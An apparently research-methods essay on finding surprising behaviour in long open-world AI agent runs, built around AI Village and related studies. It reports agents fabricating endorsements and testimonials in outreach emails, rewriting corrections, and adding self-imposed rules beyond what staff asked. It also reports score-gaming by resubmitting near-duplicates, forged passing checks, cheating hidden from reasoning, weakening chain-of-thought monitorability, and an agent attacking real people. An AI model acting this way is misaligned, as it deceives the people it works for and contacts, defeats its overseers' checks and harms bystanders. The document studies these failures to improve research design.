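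During the Village's 2025 poverty goal, the agents built a tool for checking eligibility for benefits and offered it to charities. Kozobarich says Heifer International sent a polite, probably automated rejection. Tekofsky describes what seems to be the same email in Thing of Things' *Shoshannah Tekofsky on how AI agents suck at personality tests*. The agent that received it noted that the charity had reviewed the tool and thanked the agents for it. About ten outgoing emails later, the agents were writing that the charity used the tool. After another ten, they were writing that the tool was in use worldwide.

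The agents also saved the supposed endorsement in memory as something to include in all future outreach. By the end, they were telling people that Heifer's teams used the tool to check the eligibility of more than 100 million people. This is one of the clearest cases of memory producing new behavior, because the record shows the steps in between. It also took only about twenty emails, so a run of a week or two might have been enough to find it.

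Corrections can get distorted in the same way. According to Kozobarich and Horwitz, after a human volunteer failed to reproduce Gemini 3 Pro's supposed bugs, the agent recorded that it had disproved them itself and left out the staff member who had corrected it. Another time, several agents spent a day looking for a document that had never existed and took the staff's correction as gaslighting. In a history of the Village, Claude Opus 4.5 later described this episode as a formative moment when the agents chose to trust their collective experience.

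Such a history can influence other agents only if they read it, and Kozobarich reports that they mostly don't. They write guides for newcomers without telling the newcomers where to find them, and they rediscover lessons they have already written down. The most extreme case is Claude Opus 4.6, which built a "memory palace" of 44,363 rooms that document events, conversations and thoughts about memory. AI Village compares it to a hall of mirrors because many of the memories are distorted or missing. It is surprising that the agent came up with the idea itself, but we can't tell from the number of rooms whether the palace affected its later behavior. To find out, researchers would have to count how often the agent opened a room and acted on what it found.

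Notes can also make an agent more cautious than anyone asked it to be. The Village's staff restricted unsolicited messages in the winter of 2025–26. The following summer, its GPT-5.6 agents began writing stricter rules for themselves. One of them, Luna, filled its memory with rules against bothering or messaging anyone, even though its goal was outreach to other AI agents. Luna may have added rules because each new session began with the old ones. But several GPT-5.6 agents did the same, so the model may be inclined to write such rules, or the agents may have copied each other.

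### Gemini 2.5 Pro's bugs

The longest-documented case of this kind is Gemini 2.5 Pro, which joined the Village on April 24, 2025, according to AI Digest's *Gemini 2.5 Pro*. Tekofsky writes that it logged misclicks as bugs during that summer's merchandise contest, which led it to expect that the next misclick would be a system bug too. It wrote to the help desk but ignored the reply. On July 9, the Village's 99th day, it published its plea for help as a "trapped AI". Staff diagnosed the misclicks the next day and restarted its computer. *I’m Gemini. I sold T-shirts. It was weirder than I expected* shows that it eventually got its shop online and sold four items.

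When Binksmith corrected the agents' bug reports in December, Gemini 2.5 Pro seemed to accept the correction completely. It recorded the event in its memory as "The Day 252 Operational Reset" and wrote that its whole system of named failures had come from its own mistakes.

Ten days later, during a chess tournament, it was paranoid again, Pillay (2026) reported in *TIME*. It complained to the help desk about "game-breaking bugs", and the staff suggested doing its best with workarounds, since it was the last day. According to Kozobarich and Horwitz, it accused the staff of not taking it seriously, quit the tournament and began documenting the injustice as the event's historian.

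By June 2026, Gemini 2.5 Pro believed the bugs were the work of an enemy. It wrote a "Hostile Environment Manifesto" and built a simulation so that others could experience what it was going through. According to AI Digest's Claude-written summary, it recorded 58 hostile attacks in a week when it was supposed to be playing a text adventure, and it never officially played the game. The staff asked the other agents to help, and by AI Village's count, those agents talked Gemini out of its belief in nine minutes.

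But AI Digest's profile from November 2026, also written by a Claude model, says the retraction "didn't hold for long" and the agent still blames its tools before checking them. Some of the agent's browser and typing problems were real, which makes the habit harder to correct.

Few explanations of this behavior have been tested at all. The other agents tested Gemini 2.5 Pro's own explanation, a network blockade, and disproved it. AI Village's account of the rescue includes no test of why the agent came to believe in a blockade. But after the agent dropped its belief in an enemy, it went back to pursuing its goals and was no better at them, which suggests that the belief hadn't caused its poor work. The agent probably had trouble with the interface first and then came up with the blockade to explain that trouble.

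AI Digest has also published a guest post that presents the agent as a natural case study of "compounding misalignment". The sequence of events fits AI Village's conclusion that despair pushed the model into misalignment. But one agent's history can't establish this, because repeated failures at the interface could have caused both the despair and the later conduct.

### Four hundred hours in one run or twenty

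Suppose researchers can afford 400 agent-hours, about $3,200 at the Village's rough rate of $8 an hour. They could pay for one run of 400 hours or twenty runs of 20 hours. Suppose also that there are two behaviors to find. A slow behavior first appears soon after the hundredth hour of any run. A chance behavior appears in a tenth of runs, whatever their length, perhaps because it depends on how the agent first interprets its goal.

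The single long run will produce the slow behavior but has only a 10% probability of producing the chance behavior. The twenty short runs can't produce the slow behavior, but the probability that at least one produces the chance behavior is 88% (1 − 0.9²⁰). The results below come from applying the earlier yield formula to these and two other ways of using the 400 hours.

| Design | Slow behavior | Chance behavior | Expected number found |
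|---|---|---|---|
| One run of 400 hours | 100% | 10% | 1.10 |
| Twenty runs of 20 hours | 0% | 88% | 0.88 |
| Three runs of 133 hours | 100% | 27% | 1.27 |
| One run of 120 hours and fourteen of 20 hours | 100% | 79% | 1.79 |

In this example, the mixed design does best because further hours add nothing once the slow behavior has appeared. It still does best if only half of long runs ever show the slow behavior, with expected numbers of 0.60, 0.88, 1.15 and 1.29.

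Nobody knows beforehand how long a slow behavior takes to appear. The Village ran for two or three hours each weekday in the summer of 2025, so Gemini 2.5 Pro published its plea a little over 100 running hours after joining, but only 20 to 30 hours into the merchandise contest. A fresh copy that started with the contest might have published a similar plea within 30 hours, or the plea might have depended on the earlier months of trouble with its computer, which would call for a very different experimental design.

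The chance of encountering an outside event depends more on the number of weeks an experiment spans than on the number of agent-hours. At 20 hours a week, the single run lasts twenty weeks, while twenty short runs in parallel all take place in the same week. If something like the GitHub ban happens once every ten weeks on average, the long run has an 86% chance of encountering it and the parallel runs have about a 10% chance. Doing the short runs one after another would also give an 86% chance, but only the long run would show how agents with months of work on GitHub respond to losing it.

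### When one agent has one history

A simple model shows how strongly early events can influence later behavior, an effect called path dependence. Suppose an agent's memory contains two notes about misclicks, one blaming the system and one blaming the agent. After each new misclick, the agent picks one of its notes at random and adds a new note with the same conclusion. Mathematicians call this process a Pólya urn.

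After 20 more misclicks, the number blamed on the system is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 20. About 24% of such agents will have blamed the system at least 16 times, and another 24% at most 4 times, although all the agents are identical. If they ignored their notes and flipped a coin each time, only 0.6% would blame the system 16 times or more. A researcher who saw just one agent that did so would probably conclude, wrongly in this example, that the model strongly tends to blame its tools.

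The Village has only one instance of most models, so its results can't show whether a behavior comes from the model or from that instance's history. Tekofsky offers some outside evidence about Gemini 2.5 Pro, saying in the Thing of Things interview that its habit of getting sad seems fairly stable and that other people have come across it too. She says only that GPT-5.1's unusual concern with ethics might be a particular memory trace.

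Even a day of running may not show whether a difference between models will last. *ASIWorld* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) put 14 models into a shared survival game for seven hours, all with the same harness and prompt. Claude Opus 5.5 defeated two bosses but built no shelter. Gemini 4 Argon built a complete shelter and fitted a lock but never reached a dungeon floor. These could be lasting differences between the models. But Lin and colleagues point out that an agent that builds a 37-piece shelter has less time left for dungeons, so one early decision could also explain the contrast.

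Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra finished all 37 pieces but never fitted the lock, which takes two units of wood and one of stone and appears on the same page of the guide. Lin and colleagues suggest that agents overlook such last steps when no counter tracks them. Three other models fitted the lock. Each model had only one run, so we can't tell whether the first two typically leave it out.

Lin and colleagues did not measure how much runs vary, but they call for repeated runs from different random starting points. The game makes this practical because every run can start from the same saved world. Cloos and colleagues have already shown how much identical agents can differ, since agents discovered the high throw on six of their thirteen simulated islands.

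### Fresh copies, swapped memories and saved states

The simplest way to tell whether a behavior comes from a model or its history is to give the same situation to a fresh copy, meaning the same model with an empty memory. AI Digest does this in what it calls side villages. Tekofsky asked fresh copies of the Village's models to start a Twitter account. The Claude models refused or stopped at a CAPTCHA, and GPT-5 kept trying. o3 admitted that it couldn't create one, then offered a made-up handle and password and said it would report them as the account.

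This is good evidence that o3's habit of inventing data does not depend on its months in the Village. In the Village's records, Tekofsky found that o3 would make up placeholder data, forget that it had done so and then come to believe the data was real. The fresh copies also invented data, but a short test would have missed the forgetting and the false belief because they require memory that outlasts the session.

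Tekofsky also asked agents with fresh memories to surprise each other, and they soon settled on generating random numbers. The older agents, given nearly the same goal in June 2026, invented a theory of constraints and built a gallery of 253 pages. Their shared history may have given them more material, but the lineup of models had also changed and the later group had a week, so the comparison is only suggestive.

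In a memory swap, researchers give one model the notes of another. They could run Gemini 2.5 Pro and a Claude model, each with its own notes and then with the other's. If both models report hostile bugs only when they have Gemini's notes, the notes are probably responsible. If Gemini reports them with either set of notes, the tendency probably belongs to the model. If the reports appear only when Gemini has its own notes, the model and the notes both matter. Each combination needs several runs.

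To swap memories between agents, researchers would have to change the names in the files, since Gemini 2.5 Pro's memory, for example, begins with its name. The notes also refer to documents and accounts that the other agent won't have unless researchers copy the computer too. It is often easier to remove only the lines suspected of causing the behavior. For instance, when the Village's agents had to train a leader for themselves, Claude Opus 4.7 instantly agreed to an inadequate plan by GPT-5.5. AI Village noticed that Opus 4.7's memory seemed to favor consensus and avoiding distractions. Researchers could show Opus 4.7 the same plan many times, with and without those lines, and compare how often it objects. This would take little compute, because each trial needs only one reply.

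Branching means saving an agent's full state and running several copies from that point. It costs less than starting over. Gemini 2.5 Pro took about 110 hours to reach its plea, so running ten fresh copies for that long would cost $8,800 at $8 an hour. Ten copies branched from the day before the merchandise contest would need perhaps 25 hours each, or $2,000 in total. If nine of them published a plea, the agent's earlier history or the model's tendencies had already made one likely before the contest. If only one did, either something during the contest was decisive or the original plea happened by chance. Researchers could then branch from earlier and later dates to find out when a plea became more likely.

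A branch shares everything that happened before the split, so it can't show whether a different history would have led to the same outcome. Only fresh copies that run long enough to build up their own histories can show that. It is best to save the full state regularly from the start, because nobody knows in advance which day will matter.

### Departing models and unread records

These tests are possible only while the model is still available. Gemini 3 Pro left the Village on March 9, 2026, after 316 active hours (AI Digest, *Gemini 3 Pro*), and its successor arrived the same day (AI Digest, *Gemini 3.1 Pro*). Binksmith says agents sometimes leave because the developer has shut down the model. The Village keeps their memories, but without the model nobody can run a fresh copy or a branch. In a year-long experiment, researchers should therefore run these tests soon after something odd happens,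 or include open-weight models, which they can store themselves.

The way a run is recorded can also change partway through. Kozobarich and Horwitz noticed that the written reasoning of both Gemini agents had suddenly become more relaxed, often using the phrase "easy peasy", while their chat messages were as dramatic as before. They suspect that a separate model had started summarizing the reasoning. If so, differences between the agents' recorded reasoning before and after that date would partly reflect the summarizing.

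Long runs also produce far more data than anyone reads. By November 2026, Gemini 2.5 Pro had sent 43,181 messages and taken 358,414 actions on its computer. Reviewing those actions at ten seconds each would take almost 1,000 hours, and Gemini 2.5 Pro is only one of the Village's agents. AI Digest now offers grants of $1,000 to $6,000 for studying the data and writing up the findings.

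## Working out what caused a surprising behavior

Surprising behavior in an open-world run usually has several possible causes, and researchers can rule them out only if they prepared before the run. They first write down what they expect, then record everything the agents see and do, and search the records for behavior they didn't expect. When they find some, they check whether a faulty tool or a person caused it, try to reproduce it, and change one condition at a time to find out what it depends on.

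### Predictions written before the run

A prediction is useful only if it could turn out to be wrong. "The agents will make things up" fits a large share of the incidents in the Village. If the prediction had been "The agents will send strangers false claims, but in fewer than 20 emails", the number of attempted emails, roughly 300, would have been a surprise.

Each prediction also needs a probability, because designers can list every behavior that occurs and still misjudge how common such behavior is. If they give each of twenty behaviors a 10% chance, they should expect about two to occur. If nine occur, the result is surprising even though all nine were on the list.

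People outside the team can help by writing their own lists of predictions. If several of them predicted something that the team missed, the team may have lacked experience. Everyone should keep the lists offline until the run ends, since agents with web access might find them. The team can publish a SHA-256 hash of each list at the start to prove later that nobody changed it.

Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) did something similar on a large scale in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*. They studied 2,518 records of agents doing software engineering, computer tasks and biological data analysis, and classified 6,967 mistakes using 88 categories fixed beforehand. Ten of the categories never occurred. When they examined the mistakes that fitted no category, they found a problem they had not anticipated, which was that some agents faked success, for example by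 forging a passing check. They had drafted the list partly from failed runs, so it was not purely a forecast. But behaviors that fit no listed category are a good place to look for surprises in any experiment.

### Records that outsiders can check

During the Village's 2026 fundraiser, Gemini 3.1 Pro's memory contained a long list of discussion threads it had to avoid to prevent "context collapse within the simulation". AI Village traced this to an earlier version of the memory file. Gemini had noticed that agents were repeating themselves on social media sites built for them, and had marked the threads to avoid pointless posting. When it later compressed its memory, it rewrote this sensible note as a warning that the threads threatened its sanity. Someone with only the final file could not have discovered this.

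Researchers should keep every version of each agent's memory, the exact prompts, the model's replies, the tools' output, all messages from people, and the dates of any changes to the scaffold.

The Village's staff have released most of these records in AI Digest's *AI Village dataset*, which they update roughly once a week. It contains about 1.14 million computer actions with screenshots, 123,000 chat messages and 165,000 memory entries. Researchers have to apply for access and agree not to identify people in the data or train AI systems on it without permission.

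The scaffold's code isn't public, so the dataset comes with a log of changes to the prompts, tools, memory system and lineup of agents. If agents suddenly become more cautious, a researcher can check whether the staff had just edited the prompt. AI Digest withholds the exact prompts but may share them with vetted researchers. Everyone else can only roughly reconstruct what an agent had read before it acted.

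AI Digest warns that agents sometimes misreport what happened and recommends checking their accounts against the screenshots. The dataset's summaries also contain errors, because the models that wrote them could not see inside the agents' computer sessions.

### Finding candidates in the logs

People miss a lot when they read casually. *What Do We Tell the Humans?* (Tekofsky, November 2025) reported that the staff had run 16 models for dozens to hundreds of hours without noticing any case where an agent expressed an intent to lie in its reasoning and then lied. According to Tekofsky, the staff then reviewed 109,000 reasoning summaries and found 64 such cases, some involving fake URLs. Some of these may date from after November, but people had probably overlooked many of them.

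The 64 cases are about one in every 1,700 summaries. When a behavior is this rare, even a good automatic scanner produces mostly false alarms. If a scanner wrongly flagged 1% of the other summaries, people would have to read about 1,090 false alarms to find the 64 real cases.

A search for stated intent also misses falsehoods that an agent tells without stating an intent to deceive. When Claude Opus 4.1 exaggerated Heifer International's interest in the benefits tool, its memory contained both Heifer's rejection and another agent's claim that Heifer had validated the tool. Tekofsky suggests that it held both beliefs without noticing the contradiction. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet invented user numbers for a puzzle game, it mentioned only "traction metrics to demonstrate relevance" in its reasoning. Researchers can find such cases only by comparing what agents wrote with what happened. The search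 also relied on summaries, which may have left out some statements of intent.

Other methods have similar gaps. Rahman and colleagues found 65 unsafe actions in their records, mostly needless destruction of files or data, and a keyword scan missed 77% of them. They also asked six leading models to read whole runs and find the first mistake. At best, the models found it in 27% of software engineering runs and 32% of computer-use runs, and accuracy fell as runs got longer. A small model they trained for the task did better, but these runs had at most about 200 steps, while Gemini 2.5 Pro took more than 350,000 actions in the Village. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) lists how reliable scanners are on long transcripts among the field's open questions.

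Researchers can estimate how much a search misses. One way is to test the search on examples that people found by hand, as the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) did with its cheating scanner. Even so, AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* presents the scanner's counts as lower bounds. Another way is to have two people search the same logs separately. Suppose one finds 30 incidents, the other finds 20, and 10 are on both lists. The second person found a third of the first person's incidents, which suggests that the second person's 20 are about a third of all the incidents. That puts the total at about 60, of which the two have found 40. The true total is probably higher, because both people tend to find the obvious incidents.

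Expectations can also mislead people who read logs. In 2026 a research team had fleets of four to six Claude agents work on AI alignment problems, typically for about 16 hours, and scored every result the agents submitted. After one run, the researcher in charge reported that all the agents had stayed focused. But when the team questioned copies of the agents' conversations taken partway through, they found that one agent had abandoned its own work to copy a competitor and another had submitted near-duplicates more than ten times, hoping for a lucky score. On another task, the researcher dismissed a whole run as worthless, but the same method found stretches of real work. The team suspects that people who already have an impression of a run ask their AI tools to look for what they expect. A reviewer who hasn't heard how the run went should therefore read a random sample of the logs.

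### What the written reasoning leaves out

An agent's visible reasoning is becoming a less complete record of what caused a surprising behavior. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and can better control what their reasoning shows when asked. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues add in the accompanying paper, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), that some of the properties that make agents easier to oversee are weakening faster than they had expected. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) links solving problems without visible reasoning to better initial training and some changes in model design, and links control over visible reasoning to reinforcement learning and training on text written by models. OpenAI expects reasoning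 to become harder to monitor as models become more capable.

Asking the agent afterwards isn't reliable either. In AISI's tests, models often cheated without mentioning it in their reasoning. When AISI asked them about it later, they described what they had done as wrong less than half the time.

An agent may also state a reason that doesn't explain what it did. During a test in July 2026, Anthropic's model Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) recreated the test in simulation. The model often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but its justifications were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Believing that the targets were simulated therefore can't fully explain the attacks. Researchers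 can treat an agent's stated reason as a hypothesis and test it by changing what the reason refers to and checking whether the behavior changes.

### From a candidate to a cause

Before looking for a deeper cause, researchers should rule out faulty tools by repairing them and rerunning the experiment, and check the message log for human influence. The test itself may also be flawed. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) describes how to use transcripts to find such flaws, for example that an agent had access to answers the designers meant to hide.

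Researchers should then trace the behavior back to the first thing that went wrong. In Rahman and colleagues' software engineering runs, agents made a mistake after 3% of correct steps and after 40% of incorrect ones. For computer use, the figures were 5% and 58%. A strange action late in a run may therefore result from a much earlier mistake. Rejected commands and repeated actions were mostly symptoms, while reasoning errors were more often the origin. But about 43% of failed runs had no single decisive mistake.

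The next step is to try to reproduce the behavior. The team with the fleets of Claude agents repeated two of its tasks, each with a second fleet. In one, the scoring was so easy that both fleets invented harder tests for themselves. The other task was to collect evidence for a blog post claiming that Claude's opinions had taken over the AI safety community. Both fleets ended up resubmitting nearly unchanged text to exploit random variation in the scores. Both also thought of the same unusual piece of evidence, the share of a testing framework's code changes that Claude had written, though nobody had suggested it. Two fleets are unlikely to have had such a specific idea by chance, so even one rerun was informative.

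The team changed the model, run length and number of agents for the second blog post run, and this time nobody intervened. The behavior persisted, so none of the original conditions that changed was necessary for it. If it had disappeared, the team would not have known which change was responsible. The AI Village has this problem in explaining why its second fundraiser was less successful. The models were new and the chat was closed. The agents had also just spent a week interacting with agents outside the Village, which probably encouraged them to aim their appeals at other AIs.

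Researchers can observe a messy environment to find possible causes of a surprising behavior, then test those causes in separate controlled experiments. *AIvilization v0* (2026) describes a simulated society of agents that has been open to the public since August 2025. Its designers use the public version only for claims about what happened there. For claims about what a component of the agents does, they compare versions of the agent in small experiments with identical tasks and starting conditions.

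### Recommendations from capability testing

Kapoor and colleagues make six recommendations for open-world evaluations: state what capability the trial measures and what a success would show, document interventions, analyze and release the logs, monitor the agent in real time, do dry runs, and report costs. They found that almost every published evaluation lacked at least one important practice, such as public logs or a record of interventions. Their advice is meant for measuring capability, so some of it needs adjusting when the goal is to find surprising behavior.

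Releasing logs probably helps discovery the most, because outsiders may look for things the team never considered. It also lets other people check the team's claims about a run, though it doesn't make the run repeatable. Researchers also need to know costs to compare how many discoveries different designs produce for the same money.

If the team states what a trial will measure, reviewers might ignore everything else in the logs and miss discoveries. For an exploratory run, it is better for the team to state its questions and what it will conclude from a single incident, and to leave the list of behaviors open.

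Kapoor and colleagues recommend recording interventions, which is always useful. They also allow interventions that clear incidental obstacles, but these can hide surprising behavior.

They suggest using a second agent to flag anomalies as they occur. It might have caught the invented phone number before Apple received it. But if staff correct every oddity immediately, they won't see how it develops. The false claims about Heifer, for example, grew more extravagant over tens of emails. In a discovery experiment, a monitor should alert the staff but stop the agent only when someone could get hurt.

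Dry runs let designers find and fix tool faults that would otherwise look like surprising behavior. Dry runs can also produce real surprises, which designers may fix as bugs and never report. Researchers should keep the dry-run logs and search them too.

### Six choices and 64 combinations

Designers can treat the six main choices as yes-or-no questions: whether the goal is open-ended, the scaffold is loose, the models are mixed, visitors can talk to the agents, the stakes are real, and the run is long. That gives 2⁶, or 64, combinations. Trying each one once would cost $64,000 at $1,000 a run, and the long runs would probably cost more than $1,000 each.

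A single run with all six switches on throughout may produce the most surprising behavior, because each switch can create new situations. But it can't show which switch caused any of that behavior.

Six more runs, each with one switch off, can provide initial evidence about the cause. If a behavior disappears only in the run without visitors, it probably depended on visitors. This leave-one-out design fails when either of two switches can produce the behavior. For example, if a false belief could come from either a visitor or another developer's model, it can still appear when one of them is turned off, so neither seems to matter. The design also provides little information about behaviors that appear only when a switch is off, such as those that visitors would have interrupted.

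A screening design spreads eight runs more evenly over the combinations:

| Run | Open goal | Loose scaffold | Mixed models | Visitors | Real stakes | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | on | on | on | on | on | on |
| 2 | on | on | off | on | off | off |
| 3 | on | off | on | off | on | off |
| 4 | on | off | off | off | off | on |
| 5 | off | on | on | off | off | on |
| 6 | off | on | off | off | on | off |
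| 7 | off | off | on | on | off | off |
| 8 | off | off | off | on | on | on |

Each switch is on in four runs and off in four. Its main effect is its average effect across these settings of the other switches. Researchers estimate this by subtracting the rate of the behavior in the four "off" runs from the rate in the four "on" runs. The eight runs also differ from each other much more than the leave-one-out runs do, so they may reveal a wider range of behavior.

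The drawback is that main effects can't be separated from some interactions, in which two switches together do something that neither does alone. Suppose a behavior occurs only when the models are mixed and the run is long. It then appears in runs 1 and 5, which both also used the loose scaffold. All three switches seem to raise the behavior's rate from 0% to 50%, even though the scaffold had no effect on it. In this design, each main effect is confounded with two of the 15 possible two-switch interactions.

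This matters because surprising behavior may often come from combinations. The search for the nonexistent contact list, for example, may have required one agent that invented data, others that believed it, and memories that preserved the mistake. In the example with mixed models and a long run, the leave-one-out design would have given the right answer. A run with the mixed-model and long-run switches on and the scaffold switch off would also rule out the scaffold as a cause. More generally, eight extra runs with every switch reversed separate the main effects from the pairwise interactions. Also separating all the pairwise interactions from each other takes 32 runs in a standard design.

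### How chance can mislead each design

These examples assume that an agent always behaves the same way under the same conditions, but real agents may not. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites 60,000 attempts at tasks from a coding benchmark, in which scores from single runs varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. The attempts began to diverge within the first few percent of the text the agents generated. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) adds that small early differences affect everything that follows, so longer runs vary more. Open-world runs, which can last weeks, may vary even more.

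Suppose a behavior occurs in 80% of runs whatever the settings. If it appears in the run with every switch on, there is still a 74% chance it will be missing from at least one of the six leave-one-out runs, and researchers will wrongly conclude that a switch was necessary. If the behavior occurs in half of runs, an average of three of the six switches will look necessary.

The eight-run design has the same weakness. If a behavior occurs in half of runs regardless of the settings, each switch still has a 29% chance of appearing to change its rate by at least 50 percentage points. Only one run has every switch on, so a behavior that occurs in 20% of such runs will usually not appear in it.

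More runs are the only real remedy. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) cites a calculation that detecting a two-point improvement takes about nine runs of a 500-task benchmark, while detecting a one-point improvement takes about 36. The paper's own tests used 52 runs of each pairing on a single task.

Large effects take fewer runs to detect. If turning off a switch reduces a behavior's rate from 80% to 20%, about ten runs with the switch on and ten with it off give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A leave-one-out design with ten runs per configuration takes 70 runs, or $70,000. Repeating the eight-run design three times takes 24 runs and gives 12 runs with each switch on and 12 with it off, because every run counts toward all six comparisons. But this design can miss a behavior that needs a particular combination of settings, because each switch's average effect across the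 other settings may be small.

For most teams, the sensible approach is to use one or two rich runs to find a behavior, then test only the one or two factors they suspect caused it. If they suspect the mix of models, they need comparison groups made up of copies of the same model. If they suspect the agent's history, they can swap memories or branch from a saved state.

### Dull weeks and missing results

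Readers can still get the wrong impression if researchers publish only vivid incidents, such as an agent's plea for help, and leave out the routine work. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* warns against choosing the best run after seeing the results, and choosing the strangest run is misleading for the same reason. Kapoor and colleagues note that accounts of open-world evaluations often come only from the people who ran them.

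Null results, in which a surprising behavior does not appear, are worth publishing because they help readers estimate how often it occurs. If twenty teams each run the same experiment once and a behavior occurs in 5% of runs, there is a 64% chance that at least one team sees it. If exactly one team sees it and only that team publishes, readers know of one run and one sighting, which is compatible with any rate from 2.5% to 100%. If all twenty teams publish, the upper limit falls to 25%.

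Readers need to know how many of the runs showed a behavior, and AISI's *Incident Report* gives that count. In a cybersecurity challenge, agents took unauthorized action against real people and organizations in 10 of 122 runs. That is 8%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 4% to 15% if the runs were comparable. The runs used several models, so the rate for any one model could be quite different.

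For a single long run, researchers can count hours instead. If a behavior is equally likely to occur in every hour and nobody sees it in 500 agent-hours, the 95% upper confidence limit on its rate is about 3/500, or 0.6 times per 100 hours. If reviewers read only a tenth of the logs, only 50 of those hours count and the limit rises to 6 per 100 hours.

Every account of an open-world experiment should give the number of runs, including dry runs and abandoned ones, the total agent-hours, and how many of those hours someone reviewed. It should also list the behaviors that the team predicted or searched for but did not find. The Village's staff ask researchers who find nothing interesting in the data to tell them, so that others can avoid repeating the same work.

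## Protecting people who never agreed to take part

Researchers learn most about how an agent treats charities, suppliers or critics when it deals with real ones, but these people never agreed to take part in an experiment. In other research on people, scientists describe the risks to an ethics review board beforehand and ask participants for consent. In a search for surprising behavior, researchers don't know in advance what the agents will do or whom they will contact, so they can't fully describe the risks or know whom to ask for consent.

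### The Village's outreach emails

The roughly 300 emails that Claude agents tried to send in autumn 2025 came from two vague goals that left the methods up to them. Over two weeks, four Claude models wrote to charities about their benefits tool and to games journalists about a daily puzzle they had made. Besides the false endorsement from Heifer International, Tekofsky found made-up claims in the puzzle emails. Claude Sonnet 4.5 told the owner of a games channel that it had followed the channel "for years". Claude Opus 4.1 wrote that many teachers were already using the puzzle, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet invented testimonials.

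Only a few dozen emails reached anyone, because the agents had invented most of the addresses. These mistakes protected more people than any safeguard did. That protection was already weakening by December, when Claude Opus 4.5 knew how to find real addresses.

The emails also affected Heifer, because the agents used its name to recommend a tool it had turned down. This was avoidable, since all seven emails Gemini 2.5 Pro sent were truthful.

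### A study with 39 participants

In September 2025, the Village's agents had two weeks to run an experiment on people, and they decided to study how much people trust AI recommendations. According to Tekofsky's *Research Robots*, the agents planned 90 experimental conditions and 126 participants, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet made up rooms and time slots for in-person sessions.

Staff stepped in because they worried the agents would mislead people by promising money, confidentiality and ethics approval they did not have. The confidentiality promise was false because the Village publishes almost everything its agents do. According to the Claude-written summary in AI Digest's *Design, run and write up a human subjects experiment*, the agents then removed the promise and warned people that their answers would be public. GPT-5 had also written a survey that falsely promised payment and an ethics review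 board, but it never shared it with anyone.

The agents recruited 39 people, then discovered that they had never assigned anyone to an experimental condition, so they could not make the comparison they had planned. Review boards weigh the burden on participants against what researchers could learn from a study, and the agents could no longer answer their research question. AI Digest did learn something about the agents, including from the false promises. Staff protected the participants by correcting those promises, and the originals stayed in the records.

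### The email to Rob Pike

On Christmas Day 2025, the Village's agents were supposed to do random acts of kindness. Claude Opus 4.5 decided to thank famous programmers, including Rob Pike, who helped create the Go programming language and the UTF-8 text encoding. In *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop "act of kindness"*, the programmer Willison (2025) reconstructed what happened from the Village's public records.

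Opus 4.5 found Pike's email address by adding ".patch" to the URL of a code change on GitHub, which reveals the author's email. It then needed several computer sessions to fill in the recipient, subject and text, and sent the email six minutes after announcing that it had the address. It had already thanked the creators of two other programming languages that morning and was considering thanking Linus Torvalds, who created Linux. GPT-5.2 sent a similar note to The Carpentries, a nonprofit that teaches computing skills.

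Pike wrote in a public post that he couldn't remember the last time he was so angry. Willison thought AI Digest had missed the point of its own earlier report on false emails. He argued that everyone expects agents to make mistakes, and that the real problem was letting them email strangers without human review. He thought only a person should decide to take up a stranger's time. He also disliked the signature "Claude Opus 4.5", which led some people to blame Anthropic, although Anthropic had no part in running the experiment.

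This argument doesn't depend on how long the email took to read, because an unwanted message from an agent can bother people for reasons other than lost time. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, observed in a post quoted by Willison that people dislike getting a request for help from a coworker's ChatGPT, even when they would happily help the coworker.

Binksmith replied that agents need real accounts for researchers to learn how well they can run a shop or organize an event. He thought the emails had wasted very little time, but conceded that the staff should probably have restricted the emails when the agents began writing to organizations during the poverty goal. He also said people had reacted more negatively than the team would have predicted. The staff told the agents that day to stop sending unsolicited emails. Hawking mocked the project in *Legendary Dev Loses His Mind Over AI Agent’s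 Unsolicited ‘Act of Kindness’*, but also quoted Binksmith's view that observing how agents pursue open-ended goals is "generally valuable and important".

Binksmith's defense is strong for the experiment as a whole. If 50 people each lost two minutes, they lost under two hours in total, and it is useful to learn what agents do with email before many companies give them access to it. The defense is much weaker for the email to Pike. The logs contained the choice of recipient and the full text before Opus 4.5 clicked "Send", so sending the email added only Pike's reaction. The staff could have learned much the same by asking a few programmers whether they would like such a note. They also had a warning, because AI Digest had published its account of the 300 emails five weeks earlier.

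### Suppliers and police in Stockholm

Mona, the AI agent in charge of Andon Labs' café in Stockholm, took up the time of police and suppliers who had to respond to it. Willison (2026) objects that Mona applied to the police for an outdoor seating permit with a sketch it had generated without ever seeing the street. The police sent the sketch back for revision. When Mona made a mistake with an order, it often sent the supplier several emails with the subject "EMERGENCY". Willison considers this much worse than an unwanted thank-you note and wants people to review any outgoing action that affects others.

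A member of Andon Labs' technical staff, quoted in Nova News' *Can AI chatbot Mona run a coffee shop?*, said the company wanted to see what ethical questions arise when an AI employs people, before this becomes common. That is a good reason to run the café, but it doesn't explain why nobody checked the sketch. Inexperienced café owners probably submit bad sketches too, but the police can't choose their applicants, whereas a supplier can charge extra for changes or drop a difficult customer. It was more serious that Mona signed emails to the alcohol licensing department with employees' names, because this misled officials about who they were dealing with.

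### An attack on a volunteer

The clearest harm to a bystander came from an experiment by an anonymous individual. Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a free Python library for drawing charts. In February 2026, an agent called MJ Rathbun asked to add a small performance improvement to the library. The task carried the label "Good first issue" (Willison, 2026), which matplotlib reserves for people who are learning to contribute. Matplotlib also requires a human to be involved in any new code. Shambaugh closed the request.

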